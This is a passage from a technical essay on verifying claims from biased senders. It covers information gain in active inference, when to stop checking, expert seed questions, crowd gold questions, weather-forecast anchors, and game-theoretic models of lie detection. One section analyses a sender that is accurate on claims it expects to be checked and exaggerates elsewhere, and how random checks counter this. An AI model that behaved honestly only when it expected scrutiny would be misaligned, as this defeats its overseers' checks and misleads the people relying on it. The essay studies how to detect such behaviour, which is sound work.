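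The calculations below assume that the sender behaves the same way on checked and unchecked claims. A thermometer meets this assumption, but a sender that can predict which claims will be checked might not.

### Two kinds of information gain

An active-inference agent compares its possible plans by their expected free energy, G, and favours the plan with the lowest value. Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues (2019), in *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration*, split G into three parts. Written so that each part counts as a benefit,

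−G = information gain about parameters + information gain about hidden states + expected preference

A hidden state is a fact about the current situation, such as the temperature x of one room. A parameter is a lasting feature of how states produce observations, such as a sender's bias b. Both gains are in nats. The last term is the average log probability that the agent's preferences assign to the outcomes, so it has the same units, and the agent can weigh its preferences against information. *Planning and navigation as active inference* calls the gain about parameters "novelty" and the gain about states "salience". *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) relates both gains to older statistical work on designing experiments (Lindley, 1956) and on active learning (MacKay, 1992).

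Schwartenbeck and colleagues simulated a rat in a T-shaped maze. One arm always holds a small reward, and the other holds a large reward with an unknown probability. The rat begins with the uncertain arm because it has more to learn there. If the large reward appears half the time, the rat becomes confident of this after about ten trials and switches to the safe arm. If it appears three quarters of the time, the rat mostly stays. In another version, the odds change at random from trial to trial, so the rat has nothing lasting to learn. On every trial, it looks at a cue that reveals the current odds.

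Most questions to a sender are like the cue, because the receiver asks about a room to learn about that room. A checkable claim is more like the uncertain arm, because its only value is what the receiver learns about b. The receiver already knows the temperature, or will learn it from a better source, so it gains nothing about x from A's answer. An agent that wanted information only about hidden states would never ask a question whose answer it knew.

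The standard formula needs care here. Suppose the receiver's beliefs about an unfamiliar room and about A's bias both have a standard deviation of 2, and σ = 1. Asking A about a room whose temperature the receiver knows has an expected gain about b of

½ ln(1 + 4/1) = 0.80 nats

Asking about the unfamiliar room is expected to yield ½ ln(1 + 4/5) = 0.29 nats about x, since both bias and noise blur the report. The parameter term adds another 0.80 nats, because it measures what the agent would learn about b if it also knew x. The total is 1.10 nats, and the agent would prefer the question it can't check. That total correctly measures what the receiver learns about x and b together, but all of it is knowledge of their sum. The gain about b alone is only 0.29 nats. A receiver looking for bias should rank its questions by the gain about b alone, which accounts for the receiver's uncertainty about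 x.

### Without a bias term, no reason to check

According to *Consciousness in active inference*, epistemic foraging requires an agent to have beliefs about its own uncertainty. A receiver with an identity mapping has no uncertainty about A's bias. It fixes b at zero, so the variance of its belief about b is zero, and the expected gain from any check is

½ ln(1 + 0/σ²) = 0

If a check takes any effort, this receiver has no reason to make one. Leaving b out of the model therefore removes any reason to collect the evidence that would show b was missing. If the receiver is unsure of σ, it might still check A to measure its noise, but it would count the bias as noise and stop checking once it was sure of the total.

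Schwartenbeck and colleagues simulated a similar failure by switching off the parameter term in the maze. The uncertain arm gave a reward three quarters of the time and was the better choice, but a rat that followed its preferences closely was very unlikely to discover this, while one that often acted at random discovered it slowly. This suggests that a receiver whose model may be incomplete can protect itself by checking a small share of claims at random, regardless of the gain it calculates, and looking for errors that its model doesn't predict.

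Even when the model includes the right unknown, the calculated gain can be zero. To save computation, many agents treat their beliefs about parameters as independent of their beliefs about states and observations, a simplification called mean-field factorisation. Waldeck (2026) points out in *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* that this removes the parameter gain. The gain measures how much an imagined observation would change the agent's belief about a parameter, and under this simplification the observation can't change that belief. Waldeck instead calculates the belief the agent would hold after adding one count to its tally for each imagined observation.

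Waldeck tested the method in two mazes. In one, the agent can gamble on a route that succeeds half the time, or take a safe detour through doors whose effects it doesn't know. An agent with the full method took the detour in all 300 episodes. One that planned only to reach the goal gambled every time, succeeded in about 146 episodes, and ended with the same model it started with. When Waldeck started this agent with a correct model, it took the detour every time, so it had gambled only because it didn't know what the doors did.

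In the other maze, Waldeck removed the gain terms but kept the penalty for ambiguous observations. Every unexplored cell then looked ambiguous, and the agent got no reward for finding out more. It spent every episode bumping into the wall beside its starting point. A receiver that is penalized for ambiguity but not rewarded for learning about its sources might similarly avoid any sender it doesn't know.

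In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove a general result about agents that don't experiment. In their setup, an agent chooses between an honest action and a deceptive one without knowing how likely it is to be caught if it deceives. If it never deceives, it gets no evidence about that probability, so it can indefinitely hold any belief its model allows. If it sometimes deceives, its belief settles on the true probability or the nearest value its model allows. For example, if the true probability is 60% but the agent's model allows at most 30%, the agent will end up believing 30% however often it is caught.

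The result is about the consequences of an agent's own actions, but the same reasoning applies to checks. A receiver that never checks A can go on believing that b is zero. If it does check, but its model allows only biases between −1 and 1, it will settle on 1 and keep overestimating every room's temperature by two degrees. The receiver therefore needs both a reason to check and a prior wide enough to include the true bias.

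### A procedure for checking

A receiver with a bias term can choose its checks as follows.

1. List the claims it could verify, with the cost of each check and the accuracy of the reference.
2. Calculate the expected gain about b from each.
3. Work out how much loss that gain would prevent in later decisions, and subtract the cost of the check.
4. If the best result is positive, ask the sender about that claim. Otherwise, stop.
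5. Compare the report with the reference, and update the estimate of b and its variance.
6. Start again from the top of the list.

With a prior variance of 4 and σ = 1, the first check has an expected gain of 0.80 nats. It reduces the variance to 0.8, so the second has an expected gain of ½ ln 1.8 = 0.29 nats, and the third 0.18. If the receiver knows σ, these figures don't depend on the results of the checks, because the error observed in a check doesn't affect how much that check reduces the variance.

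The receiver needs to recalculate the expected gain after every check, because each check reduces the gain from the next. Waldeck's planner keeps its beliefs about parameters fixed while it simulates a sequence of actions, so the gain doesn't shrink within a plan. A receiver that planned seven checks this way would count 0.80 nats for each, or 5.6 in all, when the seven together offer only ½ ln 29 ≈ 1.7 nats. Waldeck's agent limits the error by making a new plan after each real observation.

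This kind of exploration stops once the agent has little left to learn. In the prisoner's dilemma simulations by Mahadew and Shock, the agent also had a parameter term for learning how its partner responds to its moves. Against a partner that copied the agent's last move, with errors in 10% of moves, cooperating was much more informative than defecting between about rounds 15 and 25. This raised the agent's probability of cooperating to about 0.9. Once the agent had learned the partner's rule, the two moves became equally informative, and it kept cooperating only for the payoff. A receiver that assumes a constant bias would also stop checking permanently, but one that allows for drift would eventually find it worthwhile to check again.

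### When to stop

The expected gain from a check shrinks but never reaches zero, so the receiver also needs to know how much loss its remaining uncertainty will cause. Suppose it will use 50 later reports from A, each about a different room, and will take each corrected report as its estimate. Its loss on each is the squared error in degrees. Each check adds 1 to the loss, as much as being one degree out once. If the receiver's belief about the bias has variance v, that variance adds v to the expected loss from each report, or 50v in total.

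| Check | Gain about the bias (nats) | Variance of the bias afterwards | Loss prevented over 50 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 160 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 17.8 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.8 |

Each check adds 1 to the receiver's total loss. The seventh check reduces the expected loss from uncertainty about the bias by slightly more than that and the eighth by slightly less, so the receiver should stop after seven. The expected loss from uncertainty is then 6.9 and the total is 13.9, compared with 200 without any checks. Most of the reduction comes from the first check, and a receiver that could make only one would still cut the total to 41.

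For N later uses and a penalty of c per check, the best number of checks is roughly σ√(N/c), so quadrupling N only about doubles the number of checks. A noisier sender needs more checks. If σ were 2, the receiver should stop after 13.

If an agent simply minimised expected free energy, and its preferences penalised each check by 0.1 nats, it would make five checks whether it expected to use A 50 times or 5,000. By the calculation above, 5,000 uses would justify 70 checks. Schwartenbeck and colleagues acknowledge that information in their framework doesn't become more valuable when the agent has longer to use it, and that this conflicts with experimental results on exploration. Calculating the loss that each check prevents, as in the table, avoids this problem.

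Checks are worth making only if their results could change what the receiver does. Similarly, one of Waldeck's conditions for worthwhile exploration is that knowing the model must change the agent's route. If the receiver uses A only to find out which of two rooms is warmer, the bias cancels and it doesn't need to check. Sometimes several checks could change a decision when one couldn't. For example, a receiver might need three bad results before dropping A, so each check considered alone would look worthless. The receiver should therefore also calculate the value of small batches of checks.

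### Which claims reveal the most

The reference usually has some noise of its own. If its standard deviation is r, the expected gain about b is

½ ln(1 + v/(σ² + r²))

With v = 4 and σ = 1, this is 0.80 nats for an exact reference, 0.55 for r = 1 and 0.17 for r = 3. A check with r = 2 adds a fifth as much precision as an exact one, so it's the better choice if it uses less than a fifth of the resources, provided the reference's errors average to zero.

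*Human visual exploration reduces uncertainty about the sensed world* distinguishes an observation that is hard to predict from one that changes the observer's beliefs. It cites a finding by Itti and Baldi that unpredictable places attract people's gaze, but places that shift their beliefs attract it most strongly. The gap between report and reference has a variance of 4 + 1 = 5 with an exact reference and 14 with r = 3. When choosing checks, a receiver that looked for the least predictable result would therefore pick the noisier reference and learn less about A.

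Checks are also more informative when the claims checked are similar to the claims that matter. Suppose the receiver needs to know A's bias in occupied rooms but can check empty rooms more easily. It believes that each bias has a variance of 4 and that their correlation is 0.5. One exact check in an occupied room reduces the variance of the occupied-room bias from 4 to 0.8. One exact check in an empty room reduces it only to 3.2, and no number of checks in empty rooms can reduce it below 3.

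If the sender's error may grow with the quantity it reports, the receiver should check extreme cases. Once the receiver knows the constant part of the bias, a check on a room 6 degrees from the average is worth nine checks on rooms 2 degrees away, because the precision each check adds about the scale error rises with the square of the distance. This assumes that the error grows linearly.

A receiver with a sender model should check claims on which the sender's possible motives would lead to different reports. For example, a seller might be one of three kinds, all with σ = 1. An honest seller has no bias. A promoter overrates its own product by 3 points, underrates a rival's by 3 and reports the weather without bias. A miscalibrated seller adds 3 points to everything. The table gives the expected gain, in nats, from checking one claim when the seller is equally likely to be either of two kinds.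 A check can reveal at most 0.69 nats.

| Claim checked | Honest or promoter? | Promoter or miscalibrated? |
|---|---|---|
| Its own product | 0.53 | 0 |
| The rival's product | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| The weather | 0 | 0.53 |

Checking a claim about the weather is a good way to tell a promoter from a miscalibrated seller, and checking a claim about the seller's own product is a good way to tell a promoter from an honest seller. Neither check can do both. If the seller could be any of the three, the receiver should start with a claim about the rival's product, the only subject on which each kind would give a different report. The best claim to check next may then change, because each result rules out some explanations.

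### Seed questions for experts

Cooke's Classical Model, a 1991 method for combining experts' judgements, has built-in checks. Besides the questions of interest, the analyst asks each expert seed questions whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't. According to *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026), experts usually answer with a median and the 5th and 95th percentiles. The method scores them on how informative these answers are and on calibration, which is how well their stated probabilities fit the true answers. The product of the two scores determines each expert's weight.

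The three numbers divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The calibration score is the p-value of a statistical test of whether they do. With ten seed questions and the usual large-sample approximation, an expert scores about 0.55 if five true answers fall between their lower limit and median, and five between their median and upper limit. An expert who always guesses a little high, so that all ten true answers fall just below the median, scores about 0.001.

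The method therefore detects a consistent bias but discounts the expert rather than correcting for it. The second expert gets almost no weight, although the analyst could have used the same ten answers to the seed questions to estimate the error and shift the expert's later judgements down.

*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) collects advice on how many seed questions to ask. Clemen suggests the Classical Method probably needs more than 10. Bolger and Rowe argue that 10 aren't enough to show whether experts are calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Measuring calibration takes many more checks than the seven in the stopping example because it means estimating how often the truth falls in a range, which requires far more data than estimating an offset three times the size of the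 noise.

Seed questions can also provide less evidence than their number suggests. If an expert's errors on different questions have a correlation of 0.2, ten questions provide only as much information about the expert's average error as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.2) = 3.6 independent ones. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* derives a correction for dependence between the answers, which to a first approximation matches an existing software setting that reduces the effective number of questions. Earlier critics objected that the weights are sensitive to the choice of seed questions, but they hadn't considered this dependence.

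Evidence on how well the method works varies in quality. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment by Cooke and Goossens in which teachers at a technical institute scored better than their students on technical questions, as expected if the scores measure expertise. Cooke and Goossens also used 45 studies to compare Cooke's weights with equal weights and with using only the best expert. But they judged the methods by the same product of scores that sets Cooke's weights, and on the same seed questions. This may have favoured Cooke's method, and the comparison doesn't show how well the weights work on other questions.

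*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applies the method to a panel of language models and measures the benefit of extra seed questions. On MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, the panel's accuracy with Cooke's weights rose from 85.85% with five seed questions per subject to 87.42% with fifty. Global weighting, an alternative, rose only from 86.52% to 86.78%, so it was more accurate than Cooke's weights with five questions but less accurate with fifty. The gain of about 1.6 percentage points with Cooke's weights may or may not be worth the effort of adding forty-five questions per subject.

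### Gold questions for crowd workers

Companies that pay many people online to label images or text often mix in gold questions, whose answers the companies already know. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) reports a rule of thumb from earlier research on estimation tasks, such as guessing a product's price. If a company judges workers by their gold answers alone, the number of gold questions should be about the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, so a worker who provides 400 labels would get about 20. In the stopping example, 50 later uses at a cost of 1 justified seven checks, which is also about the square root of 50.

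With few control questions, a company can easily mistake luck for skill. *Cheaper and Better* (2015) simulated 31 workers who labelled 1,000 items and answered 10 control questions. For a worker who is right 70% of the time, ten questions estimate that rate with a standard error of about 14 percentage points. The study's selection method allows for this by penalising workers whose reliability is uncertain. It always chose fewer than ten workers, and their combined labels were more accurate than those from a method that spent the whole budget on the top scorers. With more control questions, allowing for uncertainty made less difference.

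A single accuracy score can't replace a worker's separate error rates for each correct answer, so the company needs enough gold questions with each answer, even one that is rare in the real work. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* also describes a model that picks the answers most worth validating, to correct the results and to find faulty workers. This resembles the procedure above, with the checks chosen after the workers have answered.

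Gold questions are often expensive because companies tend to use crowdsourcing where the truth is hard to obtain. Reusing a small pool saves money, but workers can learn to recognise the repeated questions and flag them. The company then can't assume that workers treat gold questions like any others.

### Anchor observations in weather forecasts

Weather centres have to correct for bias on a much larger scale. To estimate the current state of the atmosphere, they combine a short-range forecast with satellite measurements, many of which have biases that drift. A common method, variational bias correction, gives each satellite channel its own bias terms and estimates them together with the state of the atmosphere. But the forecast model also has biases, which pass into the corrections just as an error in the receiver's own thermometer would.

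To limit this problem, forecasters leave some trusted measurements uncorrected and use them as anchor observations. Some come from weather balloons and others from radio occultation, in which a satellite measures how the atmosphere bends signals from navigation satellites. Radio occultation needs little calibration because it relies on precise timing by atomic clocks. The anchors pull the estimate of the atmosphere towards the truth, and the bias terms for the other instruments then adjust to match.

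Forecasters can't put anchors everywhere. Most weather balloons go up over land, so where balloons are the main anchor, corrections over the oceans depend on the assumption that a channel's bias is similar over land and water. A new anchor would therefore improve the corrections most where that assumption is weakest, even if another site were cheaper.

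## When the sender can tell which claims will be checked

A sender that can tell which claims will be checked can be accurate on those and dishonest on others, like crowd workers who learn to recognise gold questions. Suppose sender A reports correctly whenever it expects a check and three degrees high the rest of the time. After ten expected checks, a receiver with a single bias term estimates A's bias at 0 ± 0.31 degrees. A then reports 23 for an unchecked room that is at 20. The receiver, which expected 20 ± 2, moves its estimate to 22.4, about the same as if it ignored bias. Before the checks, it was less certain about A's bias and would have moved only to 21.3, so the checks made its estimate worse.

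### Two biases instead of one

The receiver can avoid this by giving the sender two biases: b₁ for claims that the sender expects the receiver to check, and b₂ for all others. Suppose each has a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and their correlation is ρ. If expected checks reveal b₁ exactly, the receiver's best estimate of b₂ is ρb₁, with a standard deviation of

2√(1 − ρ²)

More expected checks can't reduce this. The table shows what is left for different values of ρ when σ = 1. The last column shows how many surprise checks (on claims the sender didn't expect the receiver to check) would reveal as much about b₂ as unlimited expected checks.

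| ρ | Standard deviation of b₂ | Precision of a corrected, unchecked report | Equivalent surprise checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 1.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.93 | 12 |

Even with a correlation of 0.9, unlimited expected checks improve the correction about as much as one surprise check. With a correlation of 0.5, A's corrected reports are only as precise as those of B, the unbiased sender with σ = 2.

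Assuming too high a correlation is risky. In the opening example, b₁ is 0 and b₂ is 3. A receiver that assumes ρ = 0.5 would find this b₂ unremarkable, at 1.7 standard deviations from its estimate, but one that assumes ρ = 0.9 would consider it very unlikely, at 3.4 standard deviations.

### What could justify a high correlation

A long clean record on expected checks gives no information about ρ, because those data depend only on b₁. The best justification for using a single bias for both kinds of claim is that the sender can't tell them apart, and so can't treat them differently. A thermometer can't tell them apart, and a person who doesn't know what references the receiver has may not be able to either.

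Another justification is evidence from similar senders. If the receiver has measured both biases in 30 of them and found a correlation of 0.9, the 95% interval for ρ runs from about 0.80 to 0.95. The remaining standard deviation of a new sender's b₂ could then be from 1.2 to 0.6 degrees. The receiver should also compare the sizes of the biases. If every sender exaggerates twice as much when it expects no check, the correlation is 1, but the receiver has to double b₁ to get b₂.

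The receiver can also measure the gap between one sender's two biases without knowing the true temperature. It asks about the same room twice, once in a way that suggests a check and once in a way that doesn't. Subtracting one answer from the other cancels the temperature and leaves b₂ − b₁ plus noise. Twenty pairs give the gap to within about 0.3 degrees. The method fails if the sender recognises the room and repeats its first answer.

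### Checks drawn after the report

The receiver can keep the sender from knowing which claims will be checked by collecting all the reports first and then choosing at random which ones to check. The sender can't change a report after that, so the checked claims are a fair sample of all the claims, and their average error is an unbiased estimate of the sender's average bias.

An average can hide rare lies. If a sender lies in 2% of its claims, 50 random checks have a 36% chance of missing every lie, and the receiver would need 149 checks for a 95% chance of catching at least one. If the rare lies concern the most important claims, the receiver can check those more often. Every claim must still have some chance of being checked, and the receiver should estimate the bias separately for the most important claims and for the rest.

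Some claims can't be checked at all, such as a seller's statement about its private intentions. If the sender knows which claims these are, checking a random sample of the others measures only b₁, and what the receiver can conclude about b₂ again depends on ρ.

### Claims that become checkable later

Later events can test a sender's claims unpredictably, as random checks would. A seller who says that a heater will last five years may not know which customers will keep records, or which heaters will face a hard winter. If the seller can't predict which claims will be tested, they have no basis for treating them differently. But senders can often partly predict which claims will be tested. A sender could be honest about next week, because those claims will soon be tested, but dishonest about the next twenty years, because those claims may never be.

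A late check also measures the bias the sender had when it made the claim, which may have drifted since, and a delayed penalty deters less. A sender that values each round 5% less than the one before would treat a penalty of 100 due in twenty rounds like an immediate penalty of about 36.

### Making honesty pay

Checks can change what the sender reports as well as reveal it. Let g be what the sender gains from a lie that nobody checks, q the probability of a check, and F everything the sender loses if a check exposes the lie, including the lost gain. Lying is worth g − qF on average and honesty is worth nothing extra, so the sender does better to be honest if

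qF > g

If the sender gains 10 from a lie and loses 100 if exposed, the receiver must check more than 10% of claims to deter lying. For a lie worth 30, it would have to check more than 30%, and no rate of checking would deter a lie worth 150. The receiver should therefore check most often where the sender has most to gain, which it can work out from a model of the sender.

The condition assumes that a check always exposes a lie and never mistakes an honest error for one. When reports are noisy, the receiver needs a rule, such as penalising any checked report that is more than three degrees too high. If σ = 1, this rule penalises 0.1% of checked honest reports and half of those with three degrees of bias. The receiver must then check just over 20% of claims to deter a three-degree lie worth 10. But the rule catches a one-degree lie in only 2.3% of checks, so if that lie is worth a third as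 much, even checking every claim wouldn't deter it.

A penalty that grows with the square of the error works better against small lies. If the sender gains a for each degree of exaggeration and the penalty is k times the squared error, the sender's best bias is a/(2qk). Doubling the rate of checks halves the bias but never removes it. *Truth and Deception* (2026), which separates the cost of lying from the cost of deceiving, also finds that a higher cost of lying reduces the sender's bias in equilibrium. In its model, however, messages become fully informative when the cost of lying is very low, even though the bias is then enormous, so reducing bias and making reports informative are different goals.

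Often the only penalty available to the receiver is to stop listening. Suppose being heard is worth 1 per round to the sender, and each later round counts 10% less than the one before. Losing all future rounds is then a penalty of 9. If the receiver checks a fifth of claims, the expected penalty for a lie is 1.8, so the threat deters only lies worth less than that. It deters none in the sender's last report, when there are no future rounds to lose. An alternative is to use strategy-proof mechanisms, which are rules that make truthful reporting optimal for the sender. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) points out that these mechanisms reduce the need to catch lies afterwards, as long as their assumptions hold.

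A sender deterred by checks produces the same clean record as an honest sender, so the receiver can't tell from that record how the sender would behave if the checks stopped.

### Why the receiver has to commit

A receiver that is sure it has deterred all lies expects to learn nothing from another check. If it chooses checks by expected information gain, it will stop making them, and the sender can start lying again.

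Suppose the receiver loses 1 by checking a claim and 20 from an unchecked lie, and g and F are 10 and 100 as before. If the receiver decides afresh each time, the only stable outcome is that the sender lies 5% of the time and the receiver checks 10% of claims. The rate of lying makes the receiver indifferent between checking and not checking (5% of 20 is 1), and the rate of checking makes the sender indifferent between lying and honesty. The receiver loses 1 per claim on average. If it could commit to checking 11% of claims whatever it believed, the sender would stop lying and the receiver would lose only 0.11 per claim. Without that commitment, doubling the penalty would halve the number of checks and leave the rate of lying at 5%.

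In *Cheap Talk with Costly Verification*, Shaver (2025) finds the same dependence in a richer model. The sender wants the receiver to take as high an action as possible, whatever the truth. After hearing the claim, the receiver learns the cost of checking it, which the sender doesn't know, and decides whether to check. In every equilibrium where messages influence the receiver, senders with low values lie and those with high values tell the truth. When there are three equally likely values, the sender with the lowest value keeps lying even as checks become almost free. If that sender stopped, the receiver would have no reason to check, and the sender would again gain from lying.

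In *Cheap talk and Lie detection* (Sadakane and Tam, 2022), both the sender and the receiver know the cost of a check. If all values are equally likely, the receiver's best equilibrium has three groups of senders. Those with high values make precise, true claims. Those with low values imitate them, and the receiver checks these claims at random. Those in the middle make a vague but true claim that the receiver never checks. The information from the checks is worth exactly what they cost, so the receiver benefits only from the middle group, which stays honest because a lie might be exposed. In Shaver's model, the information is worth more than the checks cost on average, because the receiver can skip the expensive ones. Both results suggest that a rule will undervalue checks if it counts only the information they provide.

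### When exposure is the only penalty

The senders in these two models are deterred by the receiver's response to an exposed lie, not by a fine. *Communication with Detectable Deceit* (Dziuda and Salas, 2018) isolates this effect by fixing the probability of detection, which removes the problem of commitment. As Sadakane and Tam describe the model, the sender always wants the receiver to take a higher action. The receiver detects a lie with a known probability and never mistakes the truth for a lie. Under some further restrictions on what the receiver may believe, there is a single informative equilibrium with two cutoffs. Senders below the lower cutoff lie by claiming to be above the upper one, and all others tell the truth.

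The cutoffs are 4 and 6 when a product's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, the receiver acts on its average belief, and a lie has a one-half chance of being detected. When the receiver catches a lie, it concludes that the quality is below 4 and acts on 2. It takes a claim between 4 and 6 literally. It acts on 6 after any higher claim that passes, because a third of those claims are lies. A seller with a product of quality 4 gains nothing by lying, because it would get 2 or 6 with equal probability, for an average of 4. A seller with a product of quality 5 would lose by lying.

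In this model, better detection reduces lying. When the detection rate rises from 50% to 90%, the share of sellers who lie falls from 40% to 15%. An honest seller of an excellent product still suffers from the others' lies, because the receiver acts as if the quality were 6 even when it is 9.

The deterrent works only because detection reveals that the claim is false without revealing the truth. Sadakane and Tam show that if a check reveals the true state instead, at the same cost, informative communication breaks down. A seller that claims 9 for a product of quality 5 would at worst have it valued at 5, so it loses nothing by lying. The checks in earlier sections reveal the truth, which the receiver needs to estimate a bias. To deter lies with such checks, the receiver has to add a penalty.

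### When the sender's aims partly match the receiver's

*Lies and consequences* (Balbuzanov, 2019) also fixes the detection probability but gives the sender a limited bias, as in Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk. If the receiver can't detect lies, a sender that wants the receiver to act one point too high can credibly say only whether the quality is above or below 3. Detection makes complete honesty possible, even if the receiver notices fewer than half of all lies.

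The receiver achieves this by responding to an exposed lie with an action far from the one claimed, such as 0 after a false high claim and 10 after a false low one. If losses are quadratic and every claim must be a single number, an honest equilibrium exists for these detection probabilities:

| Gap between the sender's and receiver's aims | Detection probabilities that allow complete honesty |
|---|---|
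| 1 | 4% to 98%, and 100% |
| 2 | 20% to 87%, and 100% |
| Above 2.5 | None below 100% |

Very good but imperfect detection fails because a sender can lie in order to be caught. Suppose the gap is 1, detection is 99% reliable, and the receiver acts on 10 after catching a false claim of 1. A seller with a product of quality 9 wants that action, so it claims 1 and gets 10 almost every time. Changing the receiver's response to a false claim of 1 doesn't help, because any response suits some sender. If senders can make vague claims, such as "at least 7", honest equilibria exist for every detection probability of at least one half, provided the gap is below 2.5.

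Balbuzanov shows that honesty can be stable, but less informative equilibria also exist at the same detection probabilities, so honesty is not guaranteed. Nobody lies in the honest equilibrium, so the receiver never gets to test the beliefs that determine its response to lies.

### When the sender commits to a reporting rule

In the models so far, the sender chooses each claim after learning the truth. Min and Ederer (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, instead let the sender commit in advance to a rule that the receiver knows, and reach the opposite conclusion about lying. A product is either good or bad, the sender always wants a sale, and the receiver buys if it thinks the probability that the product is good is at least some threshold. The receiver detects a lie with a known probability and never mistakes a true claim for a lie. A sender caught lying is not believed, but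 faces no other penalty.

Suppose a third of products are good and the receiver buys only if a product has at least a 50% chance of being good. Without detection, the sender calls every good product good and half of the bad ones good too. A product called good then has exactly a 50% chance of being good, so the receiver buys it. If the receiver starts to catch some lies, a claim that passes becomes more credible, and the sender can lie more often and still make the sale. Min and Ederer's formulas give the following results.

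| Lies detected | Bad products called good | Good products called bad | Bad products sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 25% | 67% | 0% | 50% |
| 50% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 75% | 93% | 53% | 30% |
| 90% | 96% | 81% | 14% |

When the receiver detects up to 50% of lies, the sender lies more often, which cancels the whole benefit of detection. A receiver that had to pay for detection would therefore waste its money unless it could detect more than half of the lies. Above 50%, the receiver gains, even though the sender now lies about good products too. Those lies are safe for the sender because a claim that a product is bad proves the product is good if it's exposed, and still leads to a sale if it isn't. As detection approaches 100%, the sender lies almost all the time, but the receiver learns almost everything by inverting the exposed lies, so the frequency of lies is a poor measure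 of the harm they do.

Min and Ederer find that lie detection, however reliable, doesn't change either side's payoff when there are more than two possible qualities and the receiver only decides whether to buy. In that case, an exposed lie rules out one quality without revealing which of the others is true.

Better detection can hurt the receiver if the sender's commitment is weak. Suppose the rule binds the sender only a third of the time, and the sender can say anything the rest of the time. When the chance of detecting a lie is below 25%, a claim that a product is good isn't credible enough to make a sale. The sender does best to call a good product bad and hope the lie is exposed, which helps the receiver. At 25%, claims that a product is good become just credible enough, so the sender goes back to exaggerating and the receiver's payoff drops to what it would be with no detection. The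 payoff doesn't rise again until the chance of detection passes 50%.

These senders all know the detection probability. *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion* (2026) generalises the two-state model to a sender that considers a set of possible probabilities, as it might if the receiver kept its checking rate secret.

To predict whether better detection will reduce lying, a receiver should thus ask whether the sender can commit in advance to a rule for what it reports. A salesperson who decides what to say to each customer is closer to the sender in Dziuda and Salas's model, and a ratings firm with a fixed, published method is closer to the one in Min and Ederer's. The receiver should also ask what the sender loses by being caught. Min and Ederer acknowledge that a sender who minded exposure would have a reason to lie less, which works against their result. Politicians may be such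 senders. Sadakane and Tam cite Nyhan and Reifler (2015) and Lim (2018) as evidence that fact-checking makes politicians lie less.

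## Testing whether a receiver handles biased senders

A receiver can accurately forecast a sender's next report and still be wrong about the world, so a test has to compare the receiver's beliefs with the truth. This is easiest in simulation, where the tester chooses the true values and the sender's bias. The tester shows the receiver the reports, along with the true values for a few of them, and scores its answers against the remaining true values.

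### Five test senders

Suppose the senders report room temperatures that average 20 degrees, with a standard deviation of 2. A sender gains from a high reading in a third of the rooms (s = +1), from a low reading in another third (s = −1), and from neither in the rest.

- The honest, noisy sender reports the truth with σ = 2.
- The constant-offset sender adds 3 degrees, with σ = 1.
- The inverted sender reports 40 − x, with σ = 1, so it describes a room at 22 as 18.
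- The slanted sender says only "hot" or "cold". It says "hot" for 90% of hot rooms and 50% of cold ones, the same rates as the blue-biased news station that Schulz and colleagues used.
- The stake-dependent sender adds 3s degrees, with σ = 1.

The table compares four receivers: one that learns only a precision from checked errors, one that adds a constant bias term, one that learns a free likelihood matrix, and one with a sender model that ties the bias to the stake. "Noise" means the receiver cannot model the error and counts it as scatter, and the number is the variance it would learn.

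| Test sender | Precision only | Constant bias term | Likelihood matrix | Sender model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and noisy | Represents it | Represents it | Represents it | Represents it |
| Constant offset | Noise (10) | Represents it | Represents it | Noise (10) |
| Inverted | Noise (17) | Noise (17) | Represents it | Noise (17) |
| Slanted | Noise (70% accuracy) | Represents it, if the constant shifts the log odds | Represents it | Represents it, if the sender is known to gain from "hot" |
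| Stake-dependent | Noise (7) | Noise (7) | Noise, unless each stake has its own matrix | Represents it |

No receiver represents all five senders, so testing each receiver only on the sender it was designed for would make them all look good. A designer can also combine receivers. Adding a constant to the sender model would let it represent the offset, and adding a scale error would let it represent the inverted sender.

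The tester should run each receiver with and without checked claims. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) did this with human receivers. People adjusted their reliance on an AI adviser to its reliability when they learned the right answers, but showed no significant adjustment when they didn't. Even with feedback, an adviser that had argued for the false answer four times in a row persuaded 61% of participants who had been unsure of their own answer. People didn't adjust in the same way to advice from other people, so results with one kind of sender may not carry over to another.

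### Error, coverage and recovery of the bias

The most direct measure is the receiver's error on unchecked claims. A second measure is coverage, which is how often the truth falls inside the receiver's stated 90% interval, and it should be 90%. The table gives both measures for the constant-offset sender. The receiver initially expects a room to be 20 ± 2 degrees, then hears either one report or ten reports on that room.

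| Receiver | Root-mean-square error, one report | Coverage, one report | Root-mean-square error, ten reports | Coverage, ten reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision from scatter, no checks | 2.6 | 15% | 2.9 | 0% |
| Bias treated as uncertainty, no checks | 1.8 | 82% | 1.8 | 80% |
| Precision from checked errors | 1.7 | 90% | 2.4 | 2% |
| Bias term, ten checked claims | 0.9 | 90% | 0.4 | 90% |

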